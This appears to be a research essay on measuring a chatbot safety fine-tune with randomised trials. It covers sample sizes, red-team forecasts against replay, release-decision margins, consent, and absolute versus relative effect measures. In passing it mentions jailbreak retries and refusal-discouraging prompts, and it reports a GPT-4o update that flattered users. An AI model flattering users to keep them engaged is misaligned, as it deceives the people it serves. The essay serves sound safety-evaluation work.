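A second set of prompts can reuse the requests from the first. *SafeStart* used the same requests in plain form and with wording that discourages refusals. The original model gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the plain requests and 10.0% of the reworded ones. The paper also shows why such sets must be large. Using four experts instead of eight doubled the rate on the plain requests to 2.5%, but only ten labels changed, eight from harmless to harmful and two from harmful to harmless. McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts where two models' labels differ, gives an 11% chance of a split at least that uneven if both directions were equally likely. Even rerunning the original model with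 the prompts in a different order changed the labels of eight answers to the reworded requests.

### How many turns the trial needs

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 8 harmful answers per 100,000 turns, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the two rates, the standard formula for the number of turns in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*q*₀(1 − *q*₀) + *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)] / (*q*₀ − *q*₁)²

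This gives 7.84 × 0.00048 / 0.00032², or about 37,000 turns. They would contain about 15 harmful answers from the old model and 3 from the new one. With counts that small, the 95% interval for the risk ratio would run from about 0.06 to 0.69, so the trial would show that harm fell but give only a very rough estimate of how much.

Testing whether an effect carried over requires more. Suppose the true ratio among users is 0.2 and the developer wants to rule out 0.4. These ratios differ by a factor of two, so the formula uses the logarithm of 2:

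*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1/*q*₀ + 1/*q*₁) / (ln 2)²

The result is 7.84 × 15,000 / 0.48, or about 245,000 turns in each group. The same test within one stratum can take far more. In short conversations, the old model gives only 12.5 harmful answers per 100,000 turns, so distinguishing a ratio of 0.1 from 0.2 would take about 1.4 million turns from short conversations in each group.

Both formulas treat every turn as independent, but one user may receive several harmful answers. If *k* is the number that each user receives, and harm is rare, the required sample grows by a factor of roughly

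Σ *k*² / Σ *k*

with the sums taken over all users. Suppose 30 users receive one harmful answer each and 10 users receive three each. The factor is then (30 + 90)/60, or 2, and the 245,000 turns become 490,000. If every affected user received four, it would be nearly a million. The developer can estimate this factor from the old model's logs before the trial.

In the control group of Twitter's trial, users sent an average of 6.2 offensive replies, with a standard deviation of 18.4. If the replies had been spread among users by chance alone, the standard deviation would have been about 2.5. The variance was therefore 54 times as large as expected by chance, so treating each reply as independent would have made the result look far more certain than it was. Harmful chatbot answers are much rarer and probably less concentrated, but a few people who keep retrying jailbreaks could still account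 for many of them.

A developer could reduce the amount of grading by grading only the turns in which the user's message looks risky. Katsaros and colleagues similarly enrolled people only when they first wrote a reply that a classifier rated as offensive. If the risky-looking turns make up one turn in 50 and contain all the harm, the first calculation requires grading about 720 turns per group instead of 37,000, though collecting them takes the same amount of traffic. The developer would also need to grade a sample of the other turns, since new harm could appear there.

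### The forecasts and the result

Suppose the developer randomly assigns each user to one model for the whole test, continues until each model has answered 500,000 turns, and has human readers confirm every answer the grader flags. The last column gives each forecast's score, calculated with the method Williams and colleagues used for GPT-5.4. The score is a penalty equal to the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the observed counts would have been under a perfect forecast than under the forecast being scored, so lower is better.

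| Harmful answers per 100,000 turns of all kinds, except where marked % | Short conversations | Long conversations | All | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team set A, old → new model | 50% → 5% | 10% → 7% | | |
| Red-team set B, old → new model | 20% → 2% | 8% → 2% | | |
| Old model's logs | 10 | 30 | 40 | |
| Forecast: constant risk ratio, set A | 1 | 21 | 22 | 11.5 |
| Forecast: constant risk ratio, set B | 1 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
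| Forecast: constant odds ratio, set A | 0.5 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 11.6 |
| Forecast: constant odds ratio, set B | 0.8 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Forecast: constant difference, either set | below zero | below zero | impossible | none |
| Forecast: reweighted outcomes, set A | 4,000 | 1,400 | 5,400 | about 27,000 |
| Forecast: reweighted outcomes, set B | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 | about 9,800 |
| Forecast: replay | 1 | 15 | 16 | 1.7 |
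| Forecast: no change | 10 | 30 | 40 | 66 |
| Trial result, old model | 10 | 30 | 40 | |
| Trial result, new model | 1.2 | 12 | 13.2 | 0 |

The reweighted outcomes are the new model's red-team rates applied to the users' mix of short and long conversations. The replay forecast multiplies the old model's logged harm by ratios of 0.1 and 0.5, which come from running both models on the same past conversations. If a developer replaced the impossible forecasts from the constant difference with zero, a single harmful answer would lead to an infinite penalty.

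Replay predicted the trial best in this example, and the difference showed in the long conversations. Their risk ratio in the trial was 0.40, with a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.61 after doubling the variance to account for repeated harm to the same users. That rules out set A's ratio of 0.7. Set B's 0.25 lies just outside the interval, but it has its own margin of error, so the trial doesn't clearly refute it. In short conversations, the trial's ratio of 0.12 agrees with both red-team sets, but the new model gave only six harmful answers, so the interval extends to 0.40.

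The old model's rate is 40 in both the trial and the logs. If its trial rate had been 50, the developer should have multiplied the registered ratios by 50 instead, so that a change in traffic didn't count as an error in the ratios. The old model needs to run alongside the new one so that the developer can measure this trial rate.

Testing one fine-tune in two strata can't show which measure carries over in general. Williams and colleagues compared forecasting methods across categories with a sign-flip test, which calculates how often the winner's average lead would be at least as large if each category were equally likely to favour either method. Two strata allow only four patterns of wins and losses, so the *p*-value can't be lower than 0.25. A *p*-value below 0.05 requires at least five strata.

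### How far the ratio could drift

A forecast can be wrong without changing the decision. Suppose the fine-tune also makes the model refuse 100 more harmless requests per 100,000 turns, and the developer would accept 10 such refusals to prevent one harmful answer. The fine-tune is then worth releasing if it prevents at least 10 harmful answers per 100,000 turns.

Before the trial, set A's ratios predict that the fine-tune will prevent 18, so the forecast could be 8 too high without changing the decision. In general, the decision stays the same if the error is smaller than the predicted difference minus the smallest difference that would justify the treatment. *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* derives this rule for medical treatments.

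The same margin can be stated as a ratio. If at least *c* harmful answers must be prevented and the baseline is *q*₀, the overall risk ratio has to stay below

1 − *c*/*q*₀

Here that is 1 − 10/40, or 0.75, and the forecast is 0.55. If the true ratio in short conversations is 0.1, the fine-tune prevents 9 harmful answers there, and the ratio in long conversations could rise to 0.97 before the decision changed. The developer could therefore release the model even though the two red-team sets give different results for long conversations.

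New harm is a bigger threat to this decision. If the fine-tune turned one in every 12,500 harmless answers into a harmful one, it would add 8 harmful answers per 100,000 turns and use up the whole margin. The red-team sets would probably not reveal this, but a replay of 100,000 turns would contain about eight such answers. The decision would also change if the old model's rate among users were below about 22 per 100,000, because there would be too little harm to prevent.

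If the developer would accept at most five refusals for each harmful answer prevented, the fine-tune would have to prevent at least 20 harmful answers. Set A's forecast of 18 is below that threshold, while set B's forecast of 31.5 and the replay's 24 are above it. A randomised trial is most useful when, as here, plausible forecasts lead to different decisions.

### Precedents, consent and access

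No published trial seems to have randomly assigned users to two chatbots differing only in a safety fine-tune. Lu and colleagues came close, but they don't say that they assigned their groups at random. The A/B test of flattery in GPT-5 compared two entirely different models.

Social media companies have run large randomised trials of other safety measures. Katsaros and colleagues tested a message about offensive replies on 219,052 Twitter users over six weeks. Half of the users never saw the message. Those who could see it sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, and the total number of replies didn't change significantly.

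*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users each. The first tested a filter meant to hide offensive comments, but views of such comments fell by only 12%. The filter could act only after someone had reported a comment, and by then many people had probably read it. A test on a fixed set of reported comments would have missed this delay. In the second trial, software scored posts as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

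A trial can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes how the company failed to notice that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users. The company's A/B tests seemed to show that the few users who tried the new version liked it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that such tests push models towards whatever keeps people using them. A safety trial should therefore use graded harm as its main outcome.

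The ethical objection is that the control group keeps a model the developer believes is more harmful. In the example, those users receive 134 more harmful answers than the other group. This is easier to defend if the developer was going to release the new model gradually anyway, because choosing at random who gets it first doesn't make users wait longer on average. Nextdoor released its first filter this way, in five waves over about two months. Keeping a control group is much harder to defend for conversations about suicide when replay already shows a large benefit. In that case, a developer could give everyone the new model and accept a less certain estimate, or set a rule in advance for ending the trial early.

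Twitter's privacy, policy, legal and research departments reviewed its trial beforehand, and the researchers analysed only de-identified data. The reviewers all worked for the company, so an outside board would be a stronger safeguard. The de-identified data would still need to show which turns came from the same user. Replacing each account name with a random code, and deleting the key after the trial, would keep that information without keeping names.

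Outsiders can't assign a company's users to models, and they rarely have access to the model from before the fine-tune. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) ran multi-turn adversarial tests on four chatbot products, including ChatGPT and Claude. Such an audit can expose failures in the products people use, but it can't measure the baseline among users or the effect of one fine-tune. Replaying public conversations gives a rough estimate of the baseline. To check the example's trial, outsiders would mainly need eight numbers from the developer, the counts of turns and harmful answers for each model in each stratum. Publishing these counts wouldn't reveal any conversation.

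### Which number a decision needs

The release decision above depended on the number of harmful answers prevented, which is an absolute difference. In *Three Arguments for Absolute Outcome Measures*, Sprenger and Stegenga (2017) prove that, in general, absolute differences determine which treatment someone who maximizes expected utility should choose. A treatment is worth choosing if it increases the probability of a good outcome by more than its extra cost divided by the value of that outcome. A risk ratio alone can't settle this, because a ratio of 0.2 could mean preventing either 24,000 or 32 harmful answers per 100,000 turns.

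They also argue that ratios mislead people. In an experiment they cite, participants read that a medicine halved a 50% risk of death. Only 28% correctly said it would save 25 people in 100, while 48% said it would save 50.

In *How to Measure Effect Sizes for Rational Decision Making*, Jäntgen (2023) extends the argument to treatments tested in separate trials and finds absolute measures at least as good there too. In *Measures of effectiveness in medical research*, Hoefer and Krauss (2021) object to giving absolute measures priority in reports and recommend reporting both absolute and relative reductions. They imagine a traveller whose doctor says that a vaccine lowers the risk of a deadly disease by 1.2 percentage points. She might decline it, but would probably accept if she also knew that the risk fell from 1.5% to 0.3%, an 80% reduction. Stegenga replies that they neglect his fundamental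 arguments.

*Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* accepts the proofs but notes that they assume the difference is already known for the people the decision affects. Usually someone has to infer it from a study of other people, and a difference is often the hardest measure to carry over. It may be safer to carry over a suitable ratio and multiply it by the target population's baseline. Defenders of absolute measures could reply that this method still produces a difference, which will be wrong if the ratio is wrong.

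The objection about extrapolation rules out basing the developer's decision on the difference from the red-team set, but the case for using the difference among users is unaffected. The developer can forecast that difference from a ratio or a replay, then measure it in a trial. The paper recommends reporting the risks themselves, because readers can calculate any measure from them. In the example, the developer would publish both models' rates for each stratum, on each red-team set and among users. It would also report in summary that harmful answers fell from 40 to about 13 per 100,000 turns, a reduction of 27 (95% interval 18 to 36).
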